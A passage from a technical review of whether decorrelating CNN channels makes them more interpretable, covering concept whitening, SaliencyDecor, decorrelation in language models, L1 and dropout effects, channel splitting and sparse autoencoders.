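Chen and colleagues measured how well the network separated seven concepts in the 16th layer of the ResNet-18. They computed the average cosine $d_{pq}$ between the activations for images of concept p and images of concept q, then divided it by the similarity within each concept:

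$$\frac{d_{pq}}{\sqrt{d_{pp}\,d_{qq}}}$$

A ratio of 1 means that images of two different concepts are as similar as images of the same concept. As a control, Chen and colleagues trained a network that kept batch normalisation and added a loss for classifying the seven concepts, one per channel.

| Layer | Concept labels used? | Average cosine between concepts | Average ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch normalisation | No | 0.74 | 0.94 |
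| Batch normalisation with the extra loss | Yes | About 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Concept Whitening | Yes | 0.05 | 0.35 |

Labels without whitening barely improved the ratio, and Chen and colleagues conclude that whitening is crucial. A short calculation supports them. Rotating two vectors doesn't change their inner product:

$$(Q^{T}x)\cdot(Q^{T}y) = x^{T}QQ^{T}y = x\cdot y$$

The rotation Q preserves the vectors' dot products and lengths, so the cosine between them stays the same. The labels directly determine only Q, so whitening without labels should give a similar ratio, unless the measurement pools the feature maps first or the rest of the network adapts to the rotation.

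This is good evidence that whitening can move concepts into more distinct directions, but it also moved apart images of the *same* concept. Dividing the average cosine by the average ratio gives a rough estimate of the similarity within a concept, which fell from about 0.79 to about 0.14. The representations of two airplane pictures were therefore also nearly perpendicular after whitening, though less so than those of an airplane picture and a bed picture.

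Some of the improvement may also come from centring the activations rather than from decorrelating them. For example, the vectors (3, 1) and (3, −1) have a cosine of 0.8, but subtracting their mean leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a cosine of −1. Batch normalisation also subtracts each channel's mean, but it then adds a learned shift β that can move the mean away from zero again. Subtracting the mean from the ordinary network's activations and then measuring the ratio would show how much centring contributes.

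The ratio is the same for every rotation, so it doesn't measure single channels. To test those, Chen and colleagues measured each labelled channel's area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a random image of the channel's concept activates it more than a random image of the other 79 concepts. Guessing gives 0.5. In the 16th layer, the AUC was 0.993 for "airplane", 0.966 for "person" and 0.906 for "bed". In the second layer, it was 0.818, 0.757 and 0.692 for the same concepts.

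Across 14 concepts, these channels generally scored higher than both the best single channel of an ordinary network and the directions that a linear classifier had learned in such a network from labelled examples. The classifier may have been at a disadvantage, though, because it was trained to tell the cropped objects from whole scenes but tested on telling one kind of object from others.

The labels probably account for much of the channels' purity, because the rotation step uses them to match each channel to its concept. Chen and colleagues didn't report the purity of whitened but unrotated channels, so their results don't show how much decorrelation contributes. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) uses a penalty to make labelled directions in trained networks perpendicular, and similarly warns that if the penalty dominates, the result will most likely be random perpendicular directions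 that no longer match the concepts.

The channels without labels would be a natural test of decorrelation alone, because they are whitened but have no assigned meaning. With seven concepts, these make up 505 of the 512 channels in the 16th layer. Chen and colleagues examined a few such channels in a network that classified skin lesions as malignant or benign. The channel that mattered most to the network's accuracy had no label, and its top images seemed to highlight the borders of lesions, which doctors also examine. This is encouraging, but it is only one channel, and we don't know whether an ordinary network would have had one just as clear.

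Even a labelled channel may not detect what its label suggests. In the second layer, the "airplane" channel responded to white or grey objects on a blue background, and the "bed" channel to warm colours. A network can't recognise an airplane after two layers, so the rotation aligns the channel with the closest feature available. When the scene photographs contained few examples of a concept, the channel's top images showed lookalikes, such as tents for "umbrella".

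Chen and colleagues acknowledge that complete decorrelation may be too strict, because concepts such as "airplane" and "sky" occur together. They suggest allowing correlation within groups of related channels and removing it only between groups. A later variant, *Hierarchical Semantic Tree Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Classification* (2023), adds a constraint that preserves parent–child relations among 21 concepts.

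### Other tests of Concept Whitening

Concept Whitening did worse when other researchers tested whether each channel held information about only its own concept. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a small convolutional network to decide whether handwritten digits from 1 to 6 were less than 4. They aligned one channel with "is the number 1" and another with "is the number 2", but gave "is the number 3" no channel of its own.

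The network passed Chen and colleagues' checks because its channels were less correlated, had higher AUC scores and separated the concepts better. But a classifier given any single channel's output could still predict all three concepts, including the one for which the network had received no labels. The whitened channels also gave inaccurate estimates of the concepts' importance to the final decision.

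Mahinpei and colleagues give two reasons. First, uncorrelated channels can still depend on each other, as u and v did in the earlier example. Second, the purity checks reduce each feature map to a single number. Two maps can have the same average while marking different parts of the image, and later layers can use that difference.

This second reason makes the test a harsh one for readability. A person could easily label a channel that marks only vertical strokes, but a classifier could probably use the positions of the strokes to tell a 1 from a 3, so the channel would fail the test even though its meaning is clear. The failure matters more when the goal is to explain the network's decision with the labels alone, because the later layers may be using information that the labels don't mention.

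A perfect detector for 1 also carries some information about 2, since a digit can't be both. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation*, proposed a score that allows for such relations. They first measure how well each channel i predicts each concept j, using the AUC of a small neural network. They then measure how well the true label of concept i predicts concept j, and compare the two tables of results:

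$$\mathrm{OIS} = \frac{2}{k}\,\bigl\lVert \pi(\hat c, c) - \pi(c, c)\bigr\rVert_F$$

Here π(ĉ, c) is the table for the channels, π(c, c) is the table for the true labels, and k is the number of concepts. Suppose there are two independent concepts, and each channel predicts its own concept perfectly but also predicts the other with an AUC of 0.7 instead of 0.5. The tables then differ by 0.2 in two entries, and the oracle impurity score is √(0.04 + 0.04), or 0.28. A score of 0 means each channel is exactly as informative as the true label.

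The score doesn't reward decorrelation for its own sake. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues criticise earlier measures for doing so, because concepts are often correlated in real data. They cite a standard dataset of bird photographs whose concept labels are highly correlated.

The experiments compared methods on computer-generated images of simple shapes and on a small table of synthetic data, training each method from five random seeds. On the images, Concept Whitening's channels were at least as impure as those of methods that used no concept labels. They were more impure when measured from the whole feature map than when the map was reduced to one number, which fits Mahinpei and colleagues' explanation. The ranking of methods stayed the same whether or not the concepts were correlated.

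The purest channels came from concept bottleneck models, which have no whitening step. These models train one output per concept to predict that concept's label, then classify the input from those outputs. This result doesn't show that whitening reduces purity, because concept bottleneck models use the labels to train all the layers up to the bottleneck, while Concept Whitening uses them only to rotate a layer.

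### Whitening to sharpen saliency maps

SaliencyDecor tests a different claim, that correlated features blur saliency maps. For each batch of training images, Karkehabadi and colleagues do the following:

1. Whiten the network's intermediate features in groups of 64, and classify the images from the whitened features.
2. Use the gradient of the loss to find the 25% of input features that matter least, and replace them to make a masked copy of each image.
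3. Update the weights to reduce a sum of three losses.

The total loss is

$$L = L_{\text{class}} + 0.1\,L_{\text{consistency}} + 0.01\,L_{\text{decorr}}$$

where the consistency loss grows as the network's predictions for the original and masked images diverge, and the last term penalises any remaining correlation.

The proposed mechanism is that redundant dimensions spread the gradient out. This can't be the whole explanation, because a saliency map depends only on how the output responds to the pixels, not on the coordinates in which a layer stores its features. If a classifier's score is $v^{T}z$ and W is an invertible whitening matrix, then

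$$v^{T}z = (v^{T}W^{-1})(Wz)$$

A classifier with weights $v^{T}W^{-1}$ on the whitened features Wz gives every image the same score as one with weights $v^{T}$ on the original features z, so the two have the same saliency map. Whitening can sharpen the map only if it leads training to a different function. That could well happen, since whitening changes how quickly the network learns along different directions, but it has to be shown by experiment.

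The main experiment used handwritten digits and a network with two convolutional layers. Karkehabadi and colleagues hid progressively more pixels, starting with those the saliency map ranked highest, and plotted accuracy against the percentage hidden. If the map ranks the most important pixels highest, accuracy should fall quickly, so a smaller area under the curve is better. If both axes run from 0 to 100%, the area is 100 times the average accuracy.

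The experiments compared SaliencyDecor with ordinary training and with saliency-guided training, an earlier method that uses masking and a consistency loss but no whitening. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, they also tested decorrelated batch normalisation alone.

| Training method | Whitening? | Masking and consistency loss? | Area on digits | Accuracy of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
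| Ordinary | No | No | 5,353 | 94.59% |
| Saliency-guided training | No | Yes | 4,459 | 92.77% |
| Decorrelated batch normalisation | Yes | No | Not reported | 81.40% |
| SaliencyDecor | Yes | Yes | 3,707 | 95.12% |

The missing entry is the most important one for the decorrelation hypothesis, because it would show what whitening alone does to saliency. The nearest substitute is the difference between saliency-guided training and SaliencyDecor. Saliency-guided training accounts for 54% of the total reduction in area, which leaves 46% for whitening and anything else that differs between the two methods. SaliencyDecor also uses gradients from the whitened features to choose which pixels to mask, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of whitening. Separating these effects would require a version of SaliencyDecor with only the whitening and the decorrelation penalty removed.

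A steeper curve may also mean that the network is less robust. Suppose that hiding a random fifth of the pixels lowers one network's accuracy by 5 points and another's by 25, and that hiding the most salient fifth lowers them by 15 and 35. The second network has the steeper curve, but its saliency map is no better at finding important pixels, because in both networks hiding the salient pixels lowers accuracy by 10 points more than hiding random ones. Plotting a second curve for each network, with randomly chosen pixels hidden, would reveal this.

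The training method makes this problem more likely. It trains the network to give the same output when the least salient pixels are missing, which encourages it to rely on the more salient ones. Hiding those salient pixels should then hurt the network's performance more, whether or not a person would find the map clearer.

For ResNets, the evidence on saliency consists of a few example maps, which Karkehabadi and colleagues show for photographs from CIFAR-10, Caltech-101 (a collection of objects in 101 categories) and a set of bird photographs. The maps look more concentrated on the object with SaliencyDecor than with the other methods, but the masking curve covers only digits. The researchers didn't ask people to rate the maps or score individual channels themselves.

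The accuracy results don't fill this gap. SaliencyDecor raised the ResNet-18's accuracy by 0.53 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 1.7 points on Caltech-101, from 94.5% to 96.2%. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell slightly as the weight of the decorrelation penalty increased, from 95.17% at 0.001 to 95.02% at 0.1, so there is little sign that more decorrelation is better.

The 81.40% accuracy for decorrelated batch normalisation is also puzzling. Karkehabadi and colleagues infer that whitening alone isn't enough, but Huang and colleagues found that the method improved the accuracy of ResNets on CIFAR-10. A drop of 13 points suggests that something in Karkehabadi's setup didn't suit the method, such as the learning rate or how the covariance was estimated, so the result is weak evidence about whitening in general.

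### Two tests on language models

Yan, Xiang and colleagues (2024) tested the same idea on language models, whose hidden layers have neurons instead of channels. In *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?*, they argued that decorrelation makes neurons more monosemantic. They start from the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, where activations are uncorrelated if the features are independent and the weight vectors don't overlap. They therefore treat low correlation as a sign of monosemanticity. But uncorrelated neurons aren't necessarily monosemantic, because a rotation can mix the features without introducing correlation.

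A further problem is that their correlation score compares texts rather than neurons. The score is one minus the cosine between the activations for two different inputs, averaged over 1,000 texts, so it measures whether the model represents different texts differently, not whether different neurons carry different information. For example, suppose two neurons have activations of (1, 1) on one text and (−1, −1) on another. These activation vectors point in opposite directions, so the score is 2, its highest possible value, even though the neurons are exact copies of each other.

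SaliencyDecor's penalty may have the same problem. Read literally, its published formula multiplies the feature matrix in an order that compares images with one another rather than features. This could be a notation error, since the whitening step does compare features.

Yan and colleagues added a decorrelation penalty while training Llama models on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. With the penalty, activations in the deeper layers varied more from neuron to neuron, which the team took as a sign that fewer neurons respond to each input. To check what the neurons represented, they listed the words most closely associated with the strongest dimensions in several layers. The words in the last layer formed clear themes (for example, "killed", "destroyed" and "attacked" appeared together after training on toxic text), while those in the first layer were mostly fragments.

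That comparison is between layers of a model trained with the penalty. It doesn't include the same list for a model trained without the penalty, whose themes might have been just as clear. The penalty did increase how often the answers met the researchers' criteria, for example from 44% to 56% on toxic prompts with the base version of Llama 2, but this change in behaviour doesn't show whether the model's neurons became more readable.

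A smaller experiment comes closer to a direct test because it measured both the correlation between neurons and how many meanings each neuron had. *Training for Interpretability*, an essay on a personal blog, describes a six-layer language model with about 30 million parameters, trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by larger language models. One version was trained normally, and others were trained with a penalty on the correlation between neurons' activations.

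The polysemanticity score was the entropy of a neuron's activation across categories of context. A neuron active in only one category has an entropy of 0. If its activation is split equally, the entropy is 1 bit for two categories and 2 bits for four.

At a penalty weight of 0.01, the correlation between neurons fell by about 40%, but polysemanticity rose by about 15%. The model also got worse at predicting text, with its perplexity rising by about 1.5 from a baseline of 19.8.

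The result contradicted the author's earlier essay in the same series, *A Taxonomy of Training-Time Interpretability*, which had suggested that penalising correlation would counteract superposition and make individual neurons easier to interpret. The later essay explains that the penalty failed because two neurons can be uncorrelated even if each responds to an arbitrary mixture, such as mammals and verbs for one and birds and adjectives for the other.

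This explains why polysemanticity didn't have to fall, but not why it rose. It may have risen because many concepts in stories occur together, as wheels and cars do in photographs, so a penalty can push the network to mix them. The essay includes no test of this explanation.

Damage to the model may also explain the worse scores. In the same set of experiments, a different penalty, which targeted polysemanticity directly, also made the scores worse when it was strong enough to ruin the model's predictions. A model that has learned less may have neurons that are less specialised. Comparing the decorrelated model with an ordinary one stopped early, at the same perplexity, would help to rule this out.

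The evidence is also thin because the author trained only one model per setting, so some of the 15% could be chance. As a check, the author judged whether the ten inputs that most strongly activated each of 20 random neurons per model had a single theme. Five neurons (25%) were rated monosemantic in the ordinary model and four (20%) in the decorrelated one, which is no real difference. The result is a useful counterexample to the idea that less correlation always means fewer meanings per neuron, but it doesn't show what happens in a ResNet trained on photographs.

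### The missing test in ResNets

No published study appears to have scored the individual channels of a ResNet before and after adding a correlation penalty, or to have made this comparison with and without skip connections. The most direct form of the decorrelation hypothesis is therefore untested for the networks it mainly concerns.

Several studies come close to testing whether decorrelation makes channels easier to interpret. Safaai and colleagues greatly reduced the overlap between channels in a ResNet-18, but measured only overlap and accuracy. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), Zhou, Bau and colleagues scored individual channels for how well they matched a concept, in networks that differed in regularisation, starting weights, depth, width and length of training. The same procedure would work for networks trained with a correlation penalty.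 Bau and colleagues had already found that the training technique can significantly change how many channels match a concept, so a penalty could plausibly raise or lower that number.

*Training Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks by Differentiating Class-specific Filters* (2020) trained filters in an AlexNet and a ResNet-20 to respond to particular classes, which reduced the correlation between filters for different classes to about half its usual level. This suggests that making channels more specialised can reduce correlation, but it doesn't imply that decorrelating channels makes them more specialised.

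A direct test would need at least four kinds of network: a ResNet and a plain network of the same depth and width, each trained with and without the penalty. If R and P are the average readability scores of the ResNet and the plain network, the effect of skip connections on the penalty's benefit is

$$\Delta = (R_{\text{penalty}} - R_{\text{ordinary}}) - (P_{\text{penalty}} - P_{\text{ordinary}})$$

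For example, if the penalty raised the average score from 0.84 to 0.86 in the ResNet and from 0.84 to 0.89 in the plain network, Δ would be −0.03. The penalty would help both, but skip connections would reduce the benefit. Each network would need to be trained with several random seeds, since differences this small could easily arise by chance.

*Network Dissection*'s count of unique detectors would be a misleading score here. If the penalty turned nine out of ten dog detectors into detectors for other things, the count would rise even though no channel had become clearer. Scoring each channel, by clarity or the two-image task for example, avoids this problem. The networks being compared should also have similar accuracy, because Zimmermann and colleagues found that more accurate networks tend to have less readable channels.

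In the ResNet, the experiment would have to measure correlation before and after the skip connection adds a block's input to its output. Otherwise, a null result could mean either that decorrelation doesn't help or that the residual stream was never decorrelated.

A simpler experiment could separate the effect of uncorrelated coordinates from the effect of training with a penalty. Researchers could take a trained ResNet, whiten one layer with ZCA, and score the interpretability of the original channels, the whitened channels, and several random rotations of the whitened channels. Yamagiwa and colleagues did something similar with word embeddings and found that the choice of rotation made a large difference. If whitened channels in a ResNet scored no higher than the originals, any benefit from a penalty would have to come from changing what the network learns.

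## Other ways to make channels readable, and their effect on redundancy

If redundancy makes channels hard to read, methods that make channels clearer should usually reduce redundancy, and adding redundancy should make them less clear. Researchers have developed several such methods for other purposes, and their results show how closely redundancy and readability are related.

### Dropout and a penalty on activations

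Dreyer and colleagues trained four networks on 26 ImageNet classes: ResNet-34, ResNet-50, and VGG-13 with and without batch normalisation. They ran each setting eight times and used each channel's top images to score the second-to-last layer for clarity, polysemanticity and redundancy.

In one experiment they applied dropout to 40% of the neurons. In another they added an L1 penalty, which is based on the absolute values of the layer's activations $z_i$:

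$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \frac{\lambda}{k^{+}} \sum_i |z_i|, \qquad \lambda = 80$$

Here $k^{+}$ is the number of nonzero activations. The gradient of the penalty pushes every active channel towards zero by the same amount, so a channel tends to stay active only on images where the classification loss pushes it away from zero at least as strongly.

The table gives the scores without and with each method, multiplied by 100. Readable channels have high clarity and low polysemanticity.

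| Method | Network | Clarity | Polysemanticity | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | ResNet-34 | 45.0 → 44.0 | 91.9 → 92.3 | 84.3 → 83.4 |
| Dropout | ResNet-50 | 47.1 → 47.9 | 89.6 → 89.9 | 88.9 → 89.6 |
| Dropout | VGG-13 | 41.8 → 47.1 | 83.3 → 83.7 | 81.6 → 85.1 |
| Dropout | VGG-13, batch norm | 35.5 → 39.6 | 84.7 → 78.4 | 79.1 → 81.6 |
| L1 penalty | ResNet-34 | 45.0 → 60.2 | 91.5 → 67.0 | 84.4 → 44.8 |
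| L1 penalty | ResNet-50 | 47.7 → 56.4 | 89.3 → 87.7 | 89.1 → 70.7 |
| L1 penalty | VGG-13 | 41.8 → 52.1 | 83.3 → 83.2 | 81.6 → 52.9 |
| L1 penalty | VGG-13, batch norm | 35.6 → 48.0 | 84.8 → 71.8 | 79.1 → 82.8 |

Dropout made the channels of both VGG networks clearer and more redundant, but it hardly affected the ResNets. Dropout encourages redundancy because a signal carried by one channel is lost 40% of the time, while a signal carried by two is lost only 16% of the time. Dreyer and colleagues think the channels became clearer because they became more specific to one class. For example, one VGG-13 channel responded to both feathers and sunsets, while its closest match in a network trained with dropout responded only to flamingo feathers.

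The L1 penalty made channels clearer in all four networks and reduced redundancy in three of them. That fits the hypothesis, but in the two VGG networks the scores did not all improve together. Redundancy fell by more than a third in the VGG network without batch normalisation, but polysemanticity stayed the same. In the one with batch normalisation, clarity and polysemanticity both improved although redundancy rose.

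The link between clarity and redundancy also comes partly from how the redundancy score is calculated. The score compares the average vectors of different channels' top images. If two channels are equally clear, the cosine between their averages is roughly the similarity of images between the channels divided by the similarity within each channel. Clearer channels therefore get a lower redundancy score even if their images are just as similar to those of other channels. In ResNet-34, the rise in clarity from 45.0 to 60.2 would by itself lower redundancy from 84.4 to about 63, roughly half of the actual drop. The dropout result for VGG-13 is more informative because clarity and redundancy rose together despite this effect.

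The L1 penalty may also have lowered redundancy by leaving fewer channels to compare. Dreyer and colleagues excluded channels that contributed almost nothing to any decision, and the penalty could easily have produced more such channels. Having fewer channels would by itself tend to lower the score, as in the comparison of ResNet-18 with ResNet-101. The tables of scores do not include the number of remaining channels or the networks' accuracy. Accuracy matters because Zimmermann and colleagues found that less accurate networks tend to have more readable channels.

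Between the 39th and the 399th pass through the data, ResNet-34's redundancy fell slightly, from 85.3 to 82.4, but its clarity also fell, from 45.7 to 43.3. Dreyer and colleagues suggest that the network was learning more complex concepts, or that it was overfitting the small dataset.

### Making channels redundant on purpose

Some methods deliberately make channels correlated. Shen, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks*, started from Fong and Vedaldi's finding that several channels often represent a concept together. They divided a layer's channels into groups and trained each group, without labels for parts or regions, to respond to one part of an object or one region of the image, such as a bird's head or the sky.

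If $A_k$ is the set of channels in group k, Ω is the set of all channels in the layer and $\rho_{ij}$ is the correlation between two feature maps across the training images, the added loss is

$$L_{\text{group}} = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\sum_{i,j\in A_k} (\rho_{ij}+1)}{\sum_{i\in A_k}\sum_{j\in\Omega} (\rho_{ij}+1)}$$

Each fraction compares how similar a group's channels are to each other with how similar they are to all the channels in the layer. Training lowers the loss by raising correlation within groups and reducing it between them.

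Suppose a layer has four channels in two groups of two.

| Correlation within groups | Correlation between groups | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1.00 |
| 0 | 0 | −1.20 |
| 0.8 | 0 | −1.31 |
| 1 | −1 | −2.00 |

Complete duplication has the worst loss of the four, but complete decorrelation has a worse loss than two correlated groups. DeCov, the covariance penalty described earlier, would be lowest for the decorrelated layer.

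After each pass through the training data, a clustering algorithm reassigns the channels to groups based on their current correlations. Most of the experiments used five groups. In ResNet-18, Shen and colleagues applied the loss to a layer that, if they number layers in the usual way, has 256 channels, or about 51 per group. They read the feature maps after the ReLU, which at the end of a ResNet block follows the skip connection's addition. The loss therefore probably acts on the residual stream, not just on the block's own contribution.

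The effect on accuracy was small. When a network had to recognise a single kind of animal in PASCAL-Part photographs, accuracy fell from 97.77% to 96.90% for ResNet-18 and from 97.88% to 97.30% for ResNet-50. On bird photographs and a large set of celebrity faces, the changes for the two ResNets ranged from a loss of 1.32 percentage points to a gain of 0.16.

To measure readability, Shen and colleagues checked which labelled parts of the animal each channel's active region covered, and calculated the entropy of that distribution. The entropy is 0.33 if 90% of the region falls on birds' heads and 10% on their torsos, and 1.61 if the region is spread evenly over heads, torsos, legs, tails and background. They also measured diversity, the share of an image's pixels that at least 20% of the channels cover. At equal diversity, the grouped channels were more consistent than ordinary ones, which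 did barely better than randomly shuffled feature maps.

This is evidence that a layer can be highly redundant and still readable, but the comparison favours grouped channels. With five groups, an average-sized group contains 20% of the channels, so a group whose channels mark the same region can cover a pixel by itself. A layer with 100 readable channels, each marking a different small part, would have a diversity of zero. Its diversity could rise only by lowering the activation threshold until the regions overlapped, which would make each channel look less consistent. Ordinary channels might therefore be more readable than this test suggests.

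In *Learning Interpretable Concept Groups in CNNs*, Varshneya, Ledent and colleagues (2021) also found that grouping helped, using a different measure. One loss encourages the channels in a group to be active in the same places, and a second keeps each channel's activity in one connected area. They also penalise the weights of whole groups, partly so that several groups don't learn to detect the same thing, such as cars.

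The method was tested on artificial images of coloured squares, circles and triangles, which contain 15 nameable concepts such as "red" or "red square". A small network had to report only whether a square was present. Its second layer had detectors for 10 of the 15 concepts with ordinary weight decay, and for 14 with all three new penalties. When the task required naming the shapes and colours, the network detected all the concepts well with or without the penalties.

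On real photographs, the method raised *Network Dissection*'s count of unique detectors in most cases. Duplicate channels add nothing to that count, so the increase suggests that grouping made the layer's concepts easier to detect. But the method also limits where each channel can be active, so the duplication may not have caused the increase.

### Making each channel favour one class

A more direct approach is to train every channel to specialise. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, did this with the selectivity measure that Morcos and colleagues had used earlier. If $\mu_{\max}$ is a channel's average activation for its favourite class and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its average for all the other classes, its selectivity is

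$$SI = \frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

A channel that averages 3 on dogs and 1 on everything else has a selectivity of 0.5. Leavitt and Morcos subtracted α times the average selectivity from the training loss, so a positive α makes channels more selective and a negative α less. They trained 20 networks at each setting.

An ordinary ResNet-18 reached 51.57% accuracy on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller, 200-class version of ImageNet. Even the weakest penalty encouraging selectivity lowered accuracy significantly, and at α = 5 accuracy fell to about 25%. When the penalty instead discouraged selectivity, at α = −1, average selectivity fell from 0.35 to 0.22 and accuracy rose to 53.60%. At α = −3, selectivity was only 0.12, but accuracy was about the same as without the penalty. Removing more than nine-tenths of the selectivity in a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10 lowered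 accuracy by about two points.

The network could have kept its selective signals and only rotated them out of alignment with individual channels. To check, Leavitt and Morcos searched for the linear combinations of channels with the highest selectivity. These also became less selective as the penalty grew stronger, except in the last two convolutional layers, where their selectivity hardly changed. In most of the network, then, the penalty changed what the layers represented, not just how they divided it among channels.

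These results show that forcing channels to specialise by class can lower accuracy, but a more class-selective channel isn't always more readable. Suppose there are ten classes, and a wheel detector has an average activation of 3 on cars, trucks and aeroplanes and 0 on the others. Its selectivity is 0.64. A channel with an average activation of 3 on cats and trucks and 0 on the others scores 0.80, even though it is polysemantic and the wheel detector isn't. Leavitt and Morcos didn't test whether people found selective channels easier to understand.

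They didn't measure redundancy either, but very high selectivity would probably increase it. The last stage of a ResNet-20 has 64 channels, and CIFAR-10 has ten classes. If each channel responded to only one class, an average of 6.4 channels would respond to each class, and they would tend to be active on the same images. The class-specific filters mentioned in the previous section were less correlated with filters for other classes, which is compatible with more overlap within a class.

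### Splitting a channel that has two meanings

It is also possible to make a channel more readable after training. Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, split polysemantic channels in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Their method relies on the idea that a channel with two unrelated meanings will usually get its input from different channels in the preceding layer, depending on which concept is present. They find such channels as follows:

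1. Look for a channel that matters to at least two classes. It must account for more than 3% of the network's evidence for each class in at least 75% of that class's training images.
2. For each class, calculate how much every channel in the preceding layer contributes to this channel on average.
3. Compare the two lists of contributions. If the cosine between them is below 0.5, count the channel as polysemantic.

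Channel 1660 passed the test. It mattered to both "digital clock" and "cauliflower", and the cosine between its two lists was 0.47. (It shares its number with Chu and colleagues' tandem-bicycle channel only by coincidence.)

To split the channel, Hesse and colleagues add a layer in which three copies replace it. The clock copy loses the incoming connections that matter mainly for cauliflowers, and the cauliflower copy loses those that matter mainly for clocks. Both copies keep the connections that the two concepts share, so adding them together would count the shared part twice. The third copy has only the shared connections, and the network subtracts it:

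$$(C + S) + (F + S) - S = C + F + S$$

C is the input specific to clocks, F the input specific to cauliflowers and S the shared input. Suppose a photograph of a clock gives C = 5, F = 0 and S = 1. The clock copy is then 6, the cauliflower copy 1 and the shared copy 1. The total is 6 + 1 − 1 = 6, the same as in the original channel, so the network's predictions don't change.

On new photographs, the clock copy closely followed the original channel for clocks and barely responded to cauliflowers, and the cauliflower copy did the reverse. Hesse and colleagues then split all the layer's channels that met their definition. A new channel's activation averaged 114% or 125% of the original's for images of its own concept, and −9% or −21% for images of the other concept. The shared copy stayed close to zero. They also synthesised images that strongly activate each copy of channel 1660. The two concepts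 looked more separate than before, though the clock image still contained faint traces of cauliflower.

Hesse and colleagues chose the thresholds by hand, according to the supplement to *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*. They checked the limit of 0.5 against WordNet, a database that groups words by meaning, and almost all of the class pairs below it had unrelated names. But the test could still misclassify a channel with a single meaning as polysemantic and split it, for example if the channel detects wheels on both bicycles and lorries but uses different inputs for each. The method also handles only two concepts at a time and depends on class labels, so it may work less well in earlier layers.

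Hesse and colleagues didn't measure redundancy, but splitting a channel could easily increase it. Suppose the layer already had a channel that responded only to clocks. If the clock and cauliflower signals are uncorrelated and have equal variance, this channel's correlation with the original mixed channel is 1/√2, or about 0.71. After a perfect split, its correlation with the new clock channel is 1. The split makes the layer easier to read, but it also leaves two channels carrying the same signal, a duplication that the mixing had obscured.

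### Learning a dictionary of features

Sparse autoencoders go further by replacing the channel basis altogether. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to describe a layer's activations, x, as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large set called a dictionary:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x)\,d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of feature i, $f_i(x)$ is how strongly the feature is active on this input, and b is a constant. Training makes $\hat{x}$ as close to x as possible while keeping most of the $f_i$ at zero. The dictionary usually has many more features than the layer has channels, so, unlike ICA, it can in principle undo superposition. In the pentagon example, a sparse autoencoder could learn all five directions.

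Some evidence suggests that this works for images. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that, on a benchmark based on a large user study, the features of sparse autoencoders were significantly more monosemantic than the original neurons in models such as CLIP. Monosemanticity depended most on how few features were active at once and how large the dictionary was.

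*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes an experiment on a ResNet-18 trained on 100 ImageNet classes. The dictionary had 16,384 features, of which 16 could be active for any one image. The researchers scored each feature by the share of its most strongly activating images that belonged to the most common class among them. If seven of a feature's top ten images show herons, for example, the score is 70%. Scores improved notably when training gave more weight to reconstructing the ResNet's more monosemantic dimensions. This result compares two ways of training a dictionary, so it doesn't show how much clearer either dictionary is than the ResNet's own channels.

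Dictionaries can also have redundant features. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, examined more than 600 sparse autoencoders trained on language models. They counted two features as redundant if the cosine between their directions was at least 0.7. They also ranked features by dominance, the share of total activation a feature accounts for on an average input. In the median dictionary, features in the most dominant quarter had 1.64 times as many redundant partners as the average active feature.

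The dominant features were also slightly less monosemantic. Zhang and Wang gave a language model a description of a feature and asked it to rank three texts by how strongly they would activate the feature. The model got the order right 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of features and 64.1% for the rest, compared with 17% by guessing. In this case redundancy and poor readability go together, but the difference is small and doesn't show that either causes the other. Features that are active in many contexts might be both harder to describe and more likely to have duplicates.

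The sparsity penalty removes some kinds of redundancy but not others. If two features are always active together and with equal strength, a single feature with the direction $d_i + d_j$ gives the same reconstruction with less activity. But the penalty doesn't discourage two features from having almost the same direction if they are active on different inputs. Zhang and Wang call this feature sharding. In a small language model, they found one feature that was active on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". The cosine between their directions was 0.74. In the test texts, one was active 316 times and the other 57, but only 7 times together. Adding either direction to the model's activations had similar effects on its predictions.

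These two features are redundant in what they add to the activations, but their own activations are almost uncorrelated. A covariance penalty on the features would therefore hardly affect them, even though someone studying the model might mistake them for two different concepts.

The number of duplicates counted in a dictionary depends on the similarity threshold, as it does for kernels. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) therefore averages the counts over thresholds from 0.6 to 0.9. At each threshold, it groups features so that every pair in a group has a cosine similarity above the threshold, then counts the features that share a group with at least one other.

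Making features more readable may also make them more redundant. Larger dictionaries gave more monosemantic features in CLIP, but Zhang and Wang point out that a dictionary with more features than the layer has concepts must contain either unused features or several for the same concept. They tested only language models, so image models may not have as much redundancy as they found.

### The methods side by side

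The redundancy entries in the table below are not directly comparable. Dreyer and colleagues measured the similarity of channels' top images, Shen and colleagues controlled the correlation between feature maps, and Zhang and Wang compared directions in a dictionary. Only Dreyer and colleagues measured both redundancy and readability in the same ResNets.

| Method | What it constrains | Effect on redundancy | Effect on readability | Models tested |
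|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | Reliance on any one neuron | Rose in VGG-13, little change in ResNets | Clearer in VGG-13, little change in ResNets | VGG-13, ResNet-34, ResNet-50 |
| L1 penalty | Size of activations | Fell in three of four networks | Clearer in all four, less polysemantic in two, little change in the others | VGG-13, ResNet-34, ResNet-50 |
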